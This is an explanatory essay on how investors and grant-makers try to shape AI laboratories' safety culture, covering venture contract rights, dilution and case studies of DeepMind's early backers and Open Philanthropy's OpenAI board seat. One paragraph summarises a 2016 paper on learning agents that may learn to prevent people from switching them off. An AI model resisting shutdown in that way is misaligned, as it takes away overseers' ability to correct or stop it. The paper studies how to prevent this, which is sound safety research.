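# Investors and the safety culture of technology companies: informal access, board seats and their limits

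## How an investor can influence a company

Some investors and grant-makers fund companies that build risky technology partly to make those companies more careful. These backers are *safety-motivated investors*, a term that includes grant-makers even though they receive no shares. Most of the well-documented examples come from artificial intelligence, where early backers of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped that close ties to a laboratory would give them some say in how it handled the dangers of its work. They relied on board seats, votes, and conversations with founders and staff.

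An investment can make a company safer only if it gives the investor some standing with the company, the investor uses that standing to ask for something, and the request changes what engineers and managers do. Company law and venture contracts define the investor's standing fairly exactly. The daily work of engineers and managers is much harder to observe from outside, a problem the nuclear industry has written about since the 1980s.

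### Safety culture

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term *safety culture* in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl reactor accident. People in the industry began using the term before anyone had defined it. The group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues at a nuclear plant receive, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". The IAEA's 2016 wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, extends this from nuclear plants to protection and safety in general. In any company, safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how people treat a hazard when safety competes with speed or money.

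Conflicts between safety and other goals are the important part, since almost any organisation will be careful when nothing competes with safety. Most of the advisory group's examples concern such conflicts, such as whether staff follow the procedure when a quicker method is available, whether managers pay bonuses on output alone, and what a manager tells staff who are worried about a delay in restarting the plant.

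The group conceded that the underlying attitudes are "intangible" and proposed to judge them by their visible results. It also predicted that everyone who read its description of good practice would reply, "But this is what we do already". Nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein's advice to look for places where behaviour doesn't match stated values, because they reveal a group's real assumptions. Even insiders may not be able to report those assumptions accurately. An IAEA adviser told World Nuclear News, in *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*, that culture often affects behaviour "unconsciously".

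Investors are badly placed to assess a company's safety culture because they mostly see its stated values, in the mission statement, slides and meetings with the founder. Only someone who can talk to staff at several levels and look at internal records can see the signs on the IAEA list, such as the backlog of pending work orders or whether people report errors that had no consequences. A safety-motivated investor therefore first needs a contract that grants access to staff and records.

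### Forms of access and control

*Informal access* is the opportunity investors have to meet and talk with a company's founders and staff. It carries no legal right to decide anything, and it lasts only as long as the founder is willing to talk. An investor can, however, secure part of it by contract. The NVCA's *Management Rights Letter* (2020), a model text from the American venture capital trade association, gives an investor without a board seat the right to advise management on significant business issues, meet it regularly, inspect the books and premises, receive the papers that directors receive, and address the board. The letter exists because venture funds that hold pension money can avoid certain pension rules if they have a contractual right to influence the companies they invest in. It does not oblige the company to take the advice, and it lets the company withhold "highly confidential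 proprietary information", which in a technology company could easily include the information needed to judge safety. The rights end when the investor holds no more shares, when the company lists on a stock market, and after most mergers.

*Information rights* entitle an investor to accounts, budgets and similar reports. According to Morrison & Foerster's *Common Provisions in Venture Capital Term Sheets*, companies typically grant them only to "major investors" above a set shareholding, and some investors also negotiate a catch-all right to ask about the company's business and affairs. An investor with a question about safety would most likely use this catch-all right. The NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2024) contains an optional clause in which investors give up, until the company goes public, their ordinary right under Delaware law to inspect company records. An investor can lose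 contractual rights by selling enough shares to drop below the threshold. It can also lose them at a later funding round, because the model text allows holders of enough shares to replace the whole agreement, and the new version binds earlier investors even if they never signed it.

A *board observer* may attend board meetings and usually reads the papers, but has no vote. In *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2019), the Third Circuit, an American federal appeals court, had to decide how far this role differs from a director's. Tibet Pharmaceuticals had sold shares to the public without disclosing that its operating company had defaulted on a loan, and the shares collapsed. The buyers sued, among others, two observers chosen by the bank that arranged the sale. American securities law makes directors, and people "performing similar functions", liable for such omissions with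 little regard to fault. The company had warned in its offering document that the observers might "significantly influence" the board, and the trial judge thought this arguably gave them more weight than a director with a single vote.

The appeals court disagreed, by two to one. The observers could not vote, and their loyalty lay with the bank, not the shareholders. Shareholders could not remove them, and their places would lapse automatically, for instance once the investors in the offering held less than 5% of the company. The majority compared them with a respected outside analyst, who can persuade a board but has no power over it. The case settles liability only under one section of one statute, on the wording of one document, although the law firm Proskauer, in *Third Circuit Discusses Important Differences Between Board Observers and Directors* (2019), took the court to be suggesting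 a wider application. The ruling has an advantage for a safety-motivated investor, because an observer who owes the company no director's duty of loyalty can speak openly for the backer who sent them.

A *board seat* gives the investor's nominee a vote but takes away the freedom to act only for the investor. *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) describes a start-up's board as the body that hires and fires executives, approves large budget items and initiates a sale, a share issue or a stock market listing. Whoever nominated them, directors owe a *fiduciary duty*, a legal duty of care and loyalty, to the company and its shareholders as a body. This is because the board decides on behalf of all shareholders, and a director who served only the nominator would be spending other people's money on the nominator's aims. A director with safety concerns can argue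 that an accident would ruin the company, or that regulators and customers will punish carelessness, but it is much harder to argue that the company should accept a lasting loss for the benefit of outsiders. A director can lose the seat if shareholders vote them out, or if the investor's holding falls below a level fixed in the contract.

The duty is somewhat different in a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. A director can therefore cite outsiders' safety as a reason in its own right, but the law does not specify how much weight that reason gets. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in an unlisted company those suing must together own at least 2% of the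 shares.

*Protective provisions* let certain investors veto listed decisions, such as a sale of the company or a new class of shares. They usually belong to the holders of preferred shares, the class that venture investors buy. Ewens and Malenko stress that a veto can block a transaction but cannot start one, so an investor might stop a merger that would dissolve a safety team but could not use a veto to create the team. Preferred holders commonly vote as a group, so later investors can outvote an early one, and the veto normally disappears when preferred shares convert into ordinary shares at a listing. In one variant of the NVCA agreement, the company needs the consent of directors whom the preferred holders elect, and those directors owe their duty to the company.

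*Voting control*, meaning more than half of the votes, allows a shareholder to choose the directors and to dismiss them for any reason or none. A controlling shareholder still does not run the company, and generally cannot vote on a merger or sale until the board proposes one. Voting power need not match financial stake. Founders often keep control through *supervoting shares*, whose share of the votes far exceeds their share of the company's economic value. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors. A controlling shareholder loses control by selling shares, or by letting the company issue enough new voting shares to others.

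*The threat to withhold the next round of money* requires no contract clause, and for a company about to run out of cash it can outweigh everything above. An investor can also write it into the deal. The NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* now provide for money that arrives in stages, by date or by milestone, and in principle a milestone could be a safety test. The threat weakens as the company's alternatives improve, and a company that many people want to fund can take money from someone who asks for less. Amazon's launch of rented computing in 2006 illustrates this, because it spared many internet start-ups the cost of buying their own servers. Ewens and Malenko found that investors in the affected industries then became less likely to control the board than in comparable industries that gained less.

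### What later rounds do to an early stake

Growing companies repeatedly sell new shares, and each sale shrinks the percentage that earlier investors hold, which is called *dilution*. Suppose an investor pays $10 million for 20% of a start-up, and in each of three later rounds the company issues new shares that make up 20% of the enlarged total. Each round leaves existing shareholders with 80% of their previous percentage, so the investor ends up with 20% × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 10.24%. The company values in the table are invented, but a successful start-up could grow like this.

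| Round | Shares in existence | Investor's shares | Stake if the investor buys no more | Company's value after the round | Cost of staying at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 20% | $50 million | $10 million (the original purchase) |
| Second | 12,500,000 | 2,000,000 | 16% | $200 million | $8 million |
| Third | 15,625,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.8% | $1 billion | $40 million |
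| Fourth | 19,531,250 | 2,000,000 | 10.24% | $5 billion | $200 million |

If the contract ties the investor's board seat to a holding of 12%, the investor keeps the seat through the third round and loses it in the fourth, without selling any shares. Actual thresholds vary widely. Law Insider's *Common use of Board Composition Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause under which a fund keeps its seat while it owns at least 7.5% of the common stock; on the numbers above, that seat would last until the sixth round. Another clause there sets the threshold at 2%, which would take eleven later rounds to reach. A threshold written as a number of shares, which is how the NVCA text defines a major investor, is unaffected by dilution. The type of threshold therefore matters a lot to an early investor who expects the company to grow.

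Investors usually protect their stake from dilution with a right to buy a proportionate part of each new share issue. As the last column of the table shows, keeping the stake that $10 million bought costs $248 million over three rounds. Under an optional clause in the NVCA agreement, an investor who fails even once to buy its full portion permanently loses the right. The agreement also notes that existing holders will usually waive the right to make room for new investors.

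### Who controls the board as a company ages

Ewens and Malenko used regulatory filings and a commercial database to study the boards of 7,780 American start-ups that raised venture capital between 2002 and 2017. They classified directors as executives, investors or independents. After the first round, executives (usually the founders) controlled just under half of the boards and investors controlled a fifth. On the rest, neither side had control, and an independent director could usually break a tie. After the second round, the typical board had two executives, two investors and one independent. By the fourth round, investors controlled 62% of boards. This shift happened partly because the founders' stakes were diluted, but the pattern remained when Ewens and Malenko accounted for the founders' shareholding.

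This offers only limited encouragement to anyone hoping to influence a company through ownership, for two reasons. First, Ewens and Malenko count all investors as one bloc, so if an early backer lost its seat to a larger fund, the data would still show investor control. They defend this partly by arguing that existing investors help choose the next ones and will pick people they expect to agree with. That is reasonable where everyone wants a profitable sale, but much less so where one investor wants the company to slow down and the others do not. Second, control moved towards founders over the period. Investors controlled the board after the second round in 60% of the companies that first raised money in 2003, but in only about 25% of the 2013 group. Ewens and Malenko link the change to the growing supply of private capital, which strengthened founders' bargaining position.

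### Voice and exit

An investor who dislikes what a company is doing can argue or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman named these responses *voice* and *exit* in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). One of his starting points was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. Hirschman suggested that the competition had drawn off the customers who would have complained loudest, and that public money let the railway manage without them. Exit puts pressure on an organisation only if the loss harms it, and voice tends to work better when the speaker could credibly leave.

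Safety-motivated investors have difficulty with both exit and voice. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and a grant-maker has nothing to sell. If an investor does sell, the buyer probably cares less about safety, and the company may hardly notice if other buyers are waiting. Declining to join the next funding round is the form of exit most likely to hurt, but only if the company is short of money. Voice is the remaining option, but it can become an excuse for staying. Hirschman observed that officials who doubted the Vietnam war found reasons to stay in the American government, since each could believe that policy would be worse without him. An investor who stays for the sake of influence can reason the same way for years, and will find it very hard to check whether the reasoning is sound.

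### Three tests for giving an investor credit

An investor's *counterfactual influence* is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without that investor. Nobody can observe this difference directly, but three tests help to separate stronger claims of influence from weaker ones.

**The request is on record before the change.** The record can be a letter, a contract term or a board minute. Investors and founders both have reasons to remember a good decision as a result of their relationship, and a dated request helps guard against this. Informal access leaves few records, so a claim that fails this test is unproven but may still be true.

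**The company gave something up to make the change.** It might have delayed a product, refused a contract, or moved staff and computing power away from paying work. A company sacrifices almost nothing by publishing a set of principles, and may do so unprompted for its reputation. Safety culture is about what happens when safety competes with speed or money, so a change that sacrificed neither is poor evidence that the culture changed.

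**An investor's influence is more plausible if similar companies without such an investor did not make the change.** If every firm in an industry adopted the same practice in the same year, a new law or a recent accident is a better explanation than one shareholder's persistence. Statistical studies of shareholder engagement apply this test to many companies at once, but the comparison is rough with only a handful of AI laboratories. Rivals may copy a change that an investor caused, which hides the influence. Observers of a success seem more likely to make the opposite error and give the investor too much credit, because safety-motivated investors look for founders who already share their worries, and those founders might have taken the same precautions with anyone's money.

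## DeepMind: early investors who wanted to talk to the researchers

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software able to learn most of the intellectual tasks that people can do. Most investors then thought the idea was fanciful. DeepMind's early shareholders included three who took it seriously and had at least some interest in its dangers: Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, through his venture firm Founders Fund; Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype; and Elon Musk. Google bought the company in January 2014, so none of them was a shareholder for much more than three years.

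### What the investors held

Thiel was the first of these investors. The founders had looked for funding at the Singularity Summit, a conference about superhuman machine intelligence, according to the Substack Millicosm's *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Thiel was a sensible person to look for there because his foundation has given $1.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how superhuman AI could go wrong, as Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* (2018) reported.

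Hassabis has publicly described one request from Thiel, that DeepMind move to Silicon Valley. It was unrelated to safety; Thiel doubted that anyone could build a successful big technology company elsewhere. Hassabis persuaded him that there were good reasons to stay in London, as Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* recounts, and Founders Fund invested anyway. The founders got their way before the money changed hands, when an investor's bargaining power is usually greatest.

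Pulse took the shareholdings at the time of the sale from a company filing. The percentages below are calculated from the total of 16,406,358 shares, except for Tallinn's, which is his own figure.

| Shareholder | Shares at the sale | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% |
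| Elon Musk's trust | 505,051 | 3.1% |
| Jaan Tallinn's fund | – | about 1% |

Pulse wrote that Thiel's fund owned more shares than all three founders. The fund owned more than any one of them, but fewer than the 5,039,683 shares (30.7%) they owned together.

Tallinn has written that his fund skipped DeepMind's first funding round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. Press accounts have been less reliable on him, often describing him as a backer from the start. Records at Companies House, the British company register, are consistent with his account. Luke Nosek of Founders Fund became a director on 23 February 2011, two days before DeepMind issued new shares, and Tallinn became one on 23 December 2011, five days before it issued more.

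His directorship is the second thing that accounts get wrong or leave out. He was a full director of DeepMind for just over two years, until 24 January 2014, and his biography at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded, calls him a "former investor director" of the company. The encyclopedia article *Google DeepMind* calls him only an early investor and adviser. As a director, he had a vote and the usual duty to the company, so his access to DeepMind was not purely informal. A 1% stake doesn't usually come with a board seat; even the more generous of the two contract clauses described earlier required 2%. Most likely, the founders or the larger investors wanted him on the board.

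A third error matters more for judging influence, because it implies that the company changed the investor. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, wrote that investing in DeepMind first made Tallinn afraid of superhuman AI. But Tallinn had found the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the theorist behind MIRI, in 2007 and spent most of a year reading them. He then met Yudkowsky and gave his institute $5,000. All of this happened before DeepMind existed, and Popular Science and Tallinn's later interviews both give this order of events.

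The two investors' directors could not have outvoted the founders by themselves. A DeepMind spokesperson told Pulse that the founders "always held a board majority". By headcount, this can't be right for most of 2011, when Hassabis was the only founder on the board, alongside Nosek and another outsider, David Gammon. It became true that winter, when Suleyman and Legg joined and Gammon left, making the board three founders plus Nosek and Tallinn. It stopped being true in June 2013, when, according to Companies House, another outsider, Bart Swanson, joined. From then until the sale, the founders held three of the six seats, so they could tie a vote but not win one by themselves.

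### Why Tallinn wanted to be in the room

Tallinn told the Estonian newspaper *Äripäev* that he tries to invest in AI companies simply so that he can be there and talk to people. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* repeats the remark without a date and applies it to DeepMind and to his later investment in Anthropic. He may therefore have settled on this explanation after 2011, though it fits how he has described himself elsewhere.

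He mainly had founders in mind. In an April 2026 interview on Steve Hsu's podcast *Manifold*, he said he had known Hassabis since about 2011 and was on good terms with the leaders of the top AI companies. He hoped to change the direction of their work. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) reports that he invested more than $100 million in more than 100 start-ups, hoping to steer AI towards human safety.

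On this theory a small stake is enough, because the investor isn't trying to win votes. The stake gives him a reason to be invited, and his influence then depends on whether the founder finds him worth listening to. Tallinn told Hsu's audience that he tries to catalyse good things and does not coordinate them behind the scenes, and that he doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do. A larger holding would have cost more without adding much influence, since even Founders Fund, which owned 27% of DeepMind, could not get the company to move its office.

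The approach has some merit. A founder who is undecided about a danger can learn from someone who has thought about it for years, and may listen more readily to a shareholder than to a critic. Conversation is also most useful early on, when a handful of people make all the decisions. It helps much less when a founder already agrees with the investor but still feels unable to act, and Tallinn's account of Hassabis suggests that this was the actual difficulty.

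Hassabis's plan, as Tallinn described it on the podcast, was to build a company with a comfortable lead in AI, stop at some point, and use the lead to make the technology safer. The plan depended on the lead lasting. Once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were close behind, a company that slowed down on its own would drop out of the race. Hassabis could have cared about safety as much as Tallinn did, and accepted every argument Tallinn put to him, and still have built the next system as fast as he could.

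By 2023 Tallinn was gloomy about his strategy. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor, complaining that people were concerned in private but publicly avoided any step that would address the concern. That is roughly what one would expect from informal access at its worst, where the investor hears a lot of sincere agreement but little happens as a result.

Musk wanted something more limited. He told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on a technology he thought could be dangerous, not for the return. He could do that as a shareholder without making DeepMind any more careful. Investing doesn't seem to have reassured him either. In a February 2016 email that later became public through his lawsuit against OpenAI, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress.

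### The sale to Google

DeepMind had plenty of cash when it sold itself. Its accounts, which it drew up weeks before the sale, show £32.0 million in cash at the end of 2013, up from £13.7 million a year earlier. It had raised about £25 million from new shares during the year, and its accumulated losses had grown by £6.6 million. At that rate the cash would have lasted almost five years.

But Hassabis expected costs to rise steeply, because good AI researchers were becoming expensive and he wanted many more of them. According to the Millicosm *Book Review*, Thiel couldn't or wouldn't supply the capital, and Hassabis was spending half his time pitching in California, which he hated. He decided to find a buyer. So Thiel, the largest outside shareholder, in effect withheld the next round of money, but as far as anyone has reported, he attached no safety condition. The sale that followed removed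 every investor from the company.

Musk may have helped bring in Google as DeepMind's buyer. He boasted about his DeepMind stake to Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, and the LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's book describes this as possibly an important part of why Google became interested. Musk then tried to buy DeepMind himself, and Hassabis turned him down. If this is right, an investor who had bought shares to keep watch on a risky technology drew the attention of one of the few companies rich enough to speed it up. Informal access lets investors learn about a company, but the company has little control over what they then tell others.

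Facebook offered more than Google for DeepMind, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Hassabis may have given up money for the sake of the mission. According to the same review, however, he chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, which an ambitious laboratory would have as much reason to want as a cautious one.

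Google confirmed the purchase on 26 January 2014. Reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million. According to Companies House, Google's appointees had replaced Nosek, Tallinn and the founders as directors two days earlier.

In a sale like this, the buyer acquires every share, so the former holders lose their votes and contractual rights at once, and the buyer alone chooses the directors. A small holder who objects can rarely keep their shares, because venture contracts usually contain a "drag-along" clause that forces the minority to sell once a large enough majority has agreed. At a price of $600 million, Tallinn's 1% was worth about $6 million. If he had put all of it into Google shares, he would have had no more influence there than any other small shareholder.

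Tallinn could still call Hassabis as a friend after he was no longer an investor, but Hassabis now answered to a parent company. Tallinn told Hsu that he was pretty sure a lot of Hassabis's effort goes into navigating Google's internal politics. A former investor can therefore keep his access to a founder who has much less power to make decisions.

### The ethics board and the talks on independence

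The founders tried to use an ethics board to replace what the sale to Google would take away. The technology news site The Information reported in January 2014 that Google had agreed to set up the board as part of the deal. In the fullest early account, *DeepMind and Google* (2019), written for the Economist's magazine *1843*, Hal Hodson reported that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the purchase. The agreement would give the board control of any AGI that DeepMind created. When the article appeared, neither company had said who sat on the board.

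On paper this was a stronger protection than any investor had held. Thiel's fund could not have told DeepMind's management what to do with a finished AGI. But the board's main power would begin only when AGI arrived, and nobody agrees on what would count as AGI. Until then the board would have little to decide, even though the company would be choosing its research and products and forming most of its habits in those years.

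*Ego, Fear and Money* (New York Times, 2023) described the board's only known meeting, held in 2015 at the offices of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. As an outside guardian of DeepMind's technology, Musk had thus regained some of the access he had lost as a shareholder. Later that year, he helped found and fund OpenAI, DeepMind's rival.

DeepMind's leaders also spent years negotiating for more independence from Google. Parmy Olson reported the outcome for the Wall Street Journal in *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). The leaders had sought a separate legal structure, like those nonprofit groups use, arguing that a single company should not control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks in the spring of 2021. A body of mostly senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with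 its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain.

Money explains much of this. DeepMind grew from fewer than 100 people to more than 500 under Google, and in 2015 it lost £54.3 million, of which payroll and related costs made up £44.3 million, according to Pulse. The cash it held before the sale would have covered about seven months of losses on that scale. A parent company has little reason to agree when an organisation that depends on it for salaries and computers asks to leave. The early investors could not help because they had sold their shares seven years before the talks ended.

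### Did the investors make DeepMind more careful?

DeepMind showed more interest in long-term safety than most AI laboratories of its time, and the ethics board is good evidence of that. Whether the investors had anything to do with it is harder to establish, because Legg had worried about the subject for years. Six months before Tallinn joined the board, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century in *Q&A with Shane Legg on risks from AI*, an interview that Alexander Kruel published on LessWrong in June 2011.

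The way the company raised its money makes it harder to tell whether its investors influenced it. Founders who look for backers at a conference on superhuman AI will tend to find people who think about superhuman AI, and investors who worry about it will tend to pick founders who talk about it as they do. The two sides would have resembled each other from the start, even if they had never spoken again. When a concerned investor has backed a concerned company, the resemblance may be due only to this selection and not to any influence.

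Choosing which founders to fund could still have been useful if an investor's money had allowed careful founders to succeed in place of careless ones. That is hard to claim for Tallinn, who held 1% of DeepMind and arrived after Founders Fund, so the company would almost certainly have existed without him. Founders' statements are also an unreliable guide to how careful they are. Tallinn told Hsu's listeners that a chief executive has a selfish reason to acknowledge the danger, because talented researchers understand it and won't readily follow a leader who dismisses it. He thinks many of the leaders are sincere, but an investor can't easily tell at a first meeting.

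The ethics board is the most likely example of real investor influence. Tallinn was a director while the founders were looking for a buyer, and it would be surprising if he had never discussed the safeguards with them. But no public letter or board minute shows him or any other investor asking for an ethics board. The reports credit the founders, who had the motive and the bargaining position to demand one themselves. The claim of investor influence is therefore unproven by the first test set out earlier, which requires a dated request before the change. Board papers from the winter of 2013, or a statement by Hassabis or Legg that an investor had changed their minds about a particular decision, could still alter that.

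Safety research at DeepMind is even harder to credit to its shareholders, since the company's first well-known paper on the subject appeared more than two years after they left. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examines a problem with software that learns by trial and error from rewards. If people keep switching such a system off, it may learn to prevent them from doing so, because each interruption reduces its reward. Orseau and Armstrong defined conditions under which interruptions would not distort what the system learns, and showed that one common learning method already met them and another needed only a small change.

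Tallinn's connection to this paper is through his grants, which he could have made without owning shares in DeepMind. By 2018 he had given more than $310,000 to Armstrong's institute, according to Popular Science, and he had been funding research on controlling AI since before DeepMind existed. His grants plausibly helped to keep employed the kind of researcher DeepMind later wanted to collaborate with.

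## Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board, 2017 to 2021

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, a little over a year old, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs.

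DeepMind's early investors left almost no written record of what they hoped to do with their access. Open Philanthropy (2017), by contrast, published its hopes, its reasoning and the questions it planned to use to judge the result. No other backer of an AI company has written a clearer plan for this kind of influence, although OpenAI's staff reviewed the text before publication.

### The plan

OpenAI had asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a larger deal, in which it would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years to spend as OpenAI liked, and would take a seat on the board. It expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, especially the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Karnofsky and another director, whom Open Philanthropy did not name, would jointly oversee OpenAI's work in both areas. Karnofsky also planned to visit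 the office about once a week for staff meetings. The plan combined a board vote with the kind of informal access that Jaan Tallinn had valued at DeepMind. The visits may well have been more useful than the vote, since someone who spends time with researchers every week hears things that board papers leave out.

Open Philanthropy reasoned that very few organisations in industry were openly trying to build AI that would transform the world, were at the front of the research and employed the best people. It counted OpenAI, DeepMind and possibly a third company, Vicarious. Safety researchers would need such places to work, and if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a leading laboratory would have far more influence over events than any group that only studied the risks. Open Philanthropy also thought that, since nobody can plan well ten years ahead, a close relationship with such a laboratory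 was a better use of money than any single line of research. It said it was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect.

Karnofsky expected to argue for three things: work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), to the extent that promising work existed; intensive analysis of future policy problems; and high-quality basic research. These were mild requests. OpenAI could have granted them all without delaying a system or refusing a contract, and any ambitious laboratory would want the third anyway. Even if Karnofsky had secured all three, this would have revealed little about what OpenAI would do when safety required such sacrifices. But OpenAI had no products to delay in 2017, and a funder who made harsher demands might not have got the seat.

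One disagreement between OpenAI and Open Philanthropy had also ended before the grant, so the board seat can't have resolved it. At its launch OpenAI had stressed distributing AI as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought that laboratories might need to keep some breakthroughs secret. By March 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view.

Open Philanthropy's questions for judging the grant did not strictly require it to have changed OpenAI. It planned informal yearly reviews and a deeper one after three years. It would ask whether the partnership had produced concrete differences in OpenAI's activities "and/or changes in our thinking", so the grant could pass if only Open Philanthropy's thinking had changed. It would also ask whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory and how well the two leaderships agreed. For a renewal, it would ask whether OpenAI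 appeared to be a significant positive force, and/or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it to become one, so a laboratory that would have been careful whoever funded it could also pass.

### A seat without shares

The $30 million went to a non-profit, so Open Philanthropy received no shares. It therefore had no stake for later investors to dilute, and it would not profit if OpenAI moved faster. But it also had no shareholder's vote and no protective provisions. Its published summary of the grant lists no right to keep the seat after Karnofsky or to name his successor.

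OpenAI's later history shows how much ownership and control a donor gives up. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation in 2025 and gave the non-profit 26% of it, a stake worth around $130 billion by March 2026. Open Philanthropy was one of the non-profit's main early funders, but it owns none of this stake and, as a past donor, had no vote on the conversion.

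The seat was stronger than a venture investor's in one respect. OpenAI's 2018 charter states a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, so Karnofsky could argue for the safety of outsiders without claiming that it would be profitable. He still had only one vote. The board he joined was small. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber found that the 2016 tax filing listed Musk, Altman, the chief operating officer Chris Clark and possibly one other person. By 2021 the board had nine members.

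### What Karnofsky achieved

The grant's three years ended in 2020. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy's page about the grant still contained no review and no answers to the organization's own questions. Open Philanthropy may have carried out the review and kept it private.

The existing accounts of the seat's influence are favorable but vague. A defender of the grant, who had reviewed the 2016 correspondence and discussed it with Karnofsky, described Karnofsky's role in an online discussion among effective altruists, whose movement has close ties to Open Philanthropy. He wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them, but added that a board member's counterfactual influence is always hard to establish. In a second-hand account that nobody can check, another participant recalled hearing from an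 Open Philanthropy employee that the seat had led to positive changes, which a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing.

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky about the grant. Karnofsky said that the seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time, but he did not name any decision that he had changed. He thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than the company that would otherwise have taken its place, though he accepted that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare. In one transcript, he appears to deny that the grant was among Open Philanthropy's better ones, but the sentence makes little sense as transcribed, and the rest of his answer suggests that he meant the opposite.

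Silence is weaker evidence here than elsewhere because directors have to keep board business confidential. Helen Toner, who joined the board after Karnofsky, still had confidentiality duties in 2024, months after she had left. But the first of the three tests requires a document showing a dated request made before the change. No such document is public, so the seat fails that test on the public record.

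Supporters of the grant have offered one concrete example of a possible benefit. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had then secured on alignment over the next four years, and one supporter wrote that this had made the grant worthwhile. Keeping the promise would at least take resources, but it came nearly two years after Karnofsky left, and nobody has connected it to a request from him. It was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured. A sceptic pointed out that the computing power used to train leading models had been growing by about 4.2 times a year. If OpenAI's total supply grew at that rate for four years, it would be about 311 times as large, and the promised share would be less than 0.1% of it.

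### From the capped-profit company to the Anthropic departures

The biggest change at OpenAI during Karnofsky's term was commercial. In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" subsidiary, whose investors could receive profits up to a fixed limit. The non-profit's board still governed everything, so on paper its directors now had authority over a business as well as a laboratory. The subsidiary could also raise sums that no grant-maker was offering. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, a hundred times what Open Philanthropy was paying annually. Karnofsky was a director throughout, but it is unclear how he argued or voted.

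Late in 2020 a group of senior staff left OpenAI to found Anthropic. They included Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, whom Karnofsky had married in 2017. Mathews and Goldman wrote in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (2025) that the group left partly because it thought OpenAI was focusing too much on commercial products and giving safety research less weight. These are the views of people who then built a competitor, and they may have had other reasons. Even so, some of the employees who cared most about safety concluded that OpenAI's priorities were moving the wrong way while Karnofsky sat on the board to oversee them.

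A senior scientist and other researchers who later formed Anthropic seem to have asked OpenAI's board to push Altman out, and to have left after that failed. The account comes from a New York Times report, based on three unnamed people, which Willison quotes in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*.

If the report is accurate, this was the most important occasion in four years for a director with Karnofsky's brief, but his part in it remains unclear. He may have backed the researchers and failed to persuade his colleagues, or he may have thought the researchers were wrong. He may also have stood aside because his wife and brother-in-law were among those about to leave, which would have left the director responsible for safety with no say in the most serious dispute about it. These possibilities don't prove that the seat was worthless, but they show how little one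 vote can do when the rest of the board supports the chief executive.

### The handover to Helen Toner

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife had helped launch Anthropic. On 8 September OpenAI (2021) announced that Toner had joined. She was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that Open Philanthropy had paid to set up, and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy.

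OpenAI's announcement did not mention Karnofsky, and for two years the idea that he had picked Toner was only a guess, made by Loeber in November 2023 from her employment history. An August 2024 Financial Times interview, *Helen Toner on the OpenAI coup*, gives better evidence. It reports that Karnofsky was looking for a replacement and invited her to join. The board still had to accept her, and nothing published shows that it was obliged to.

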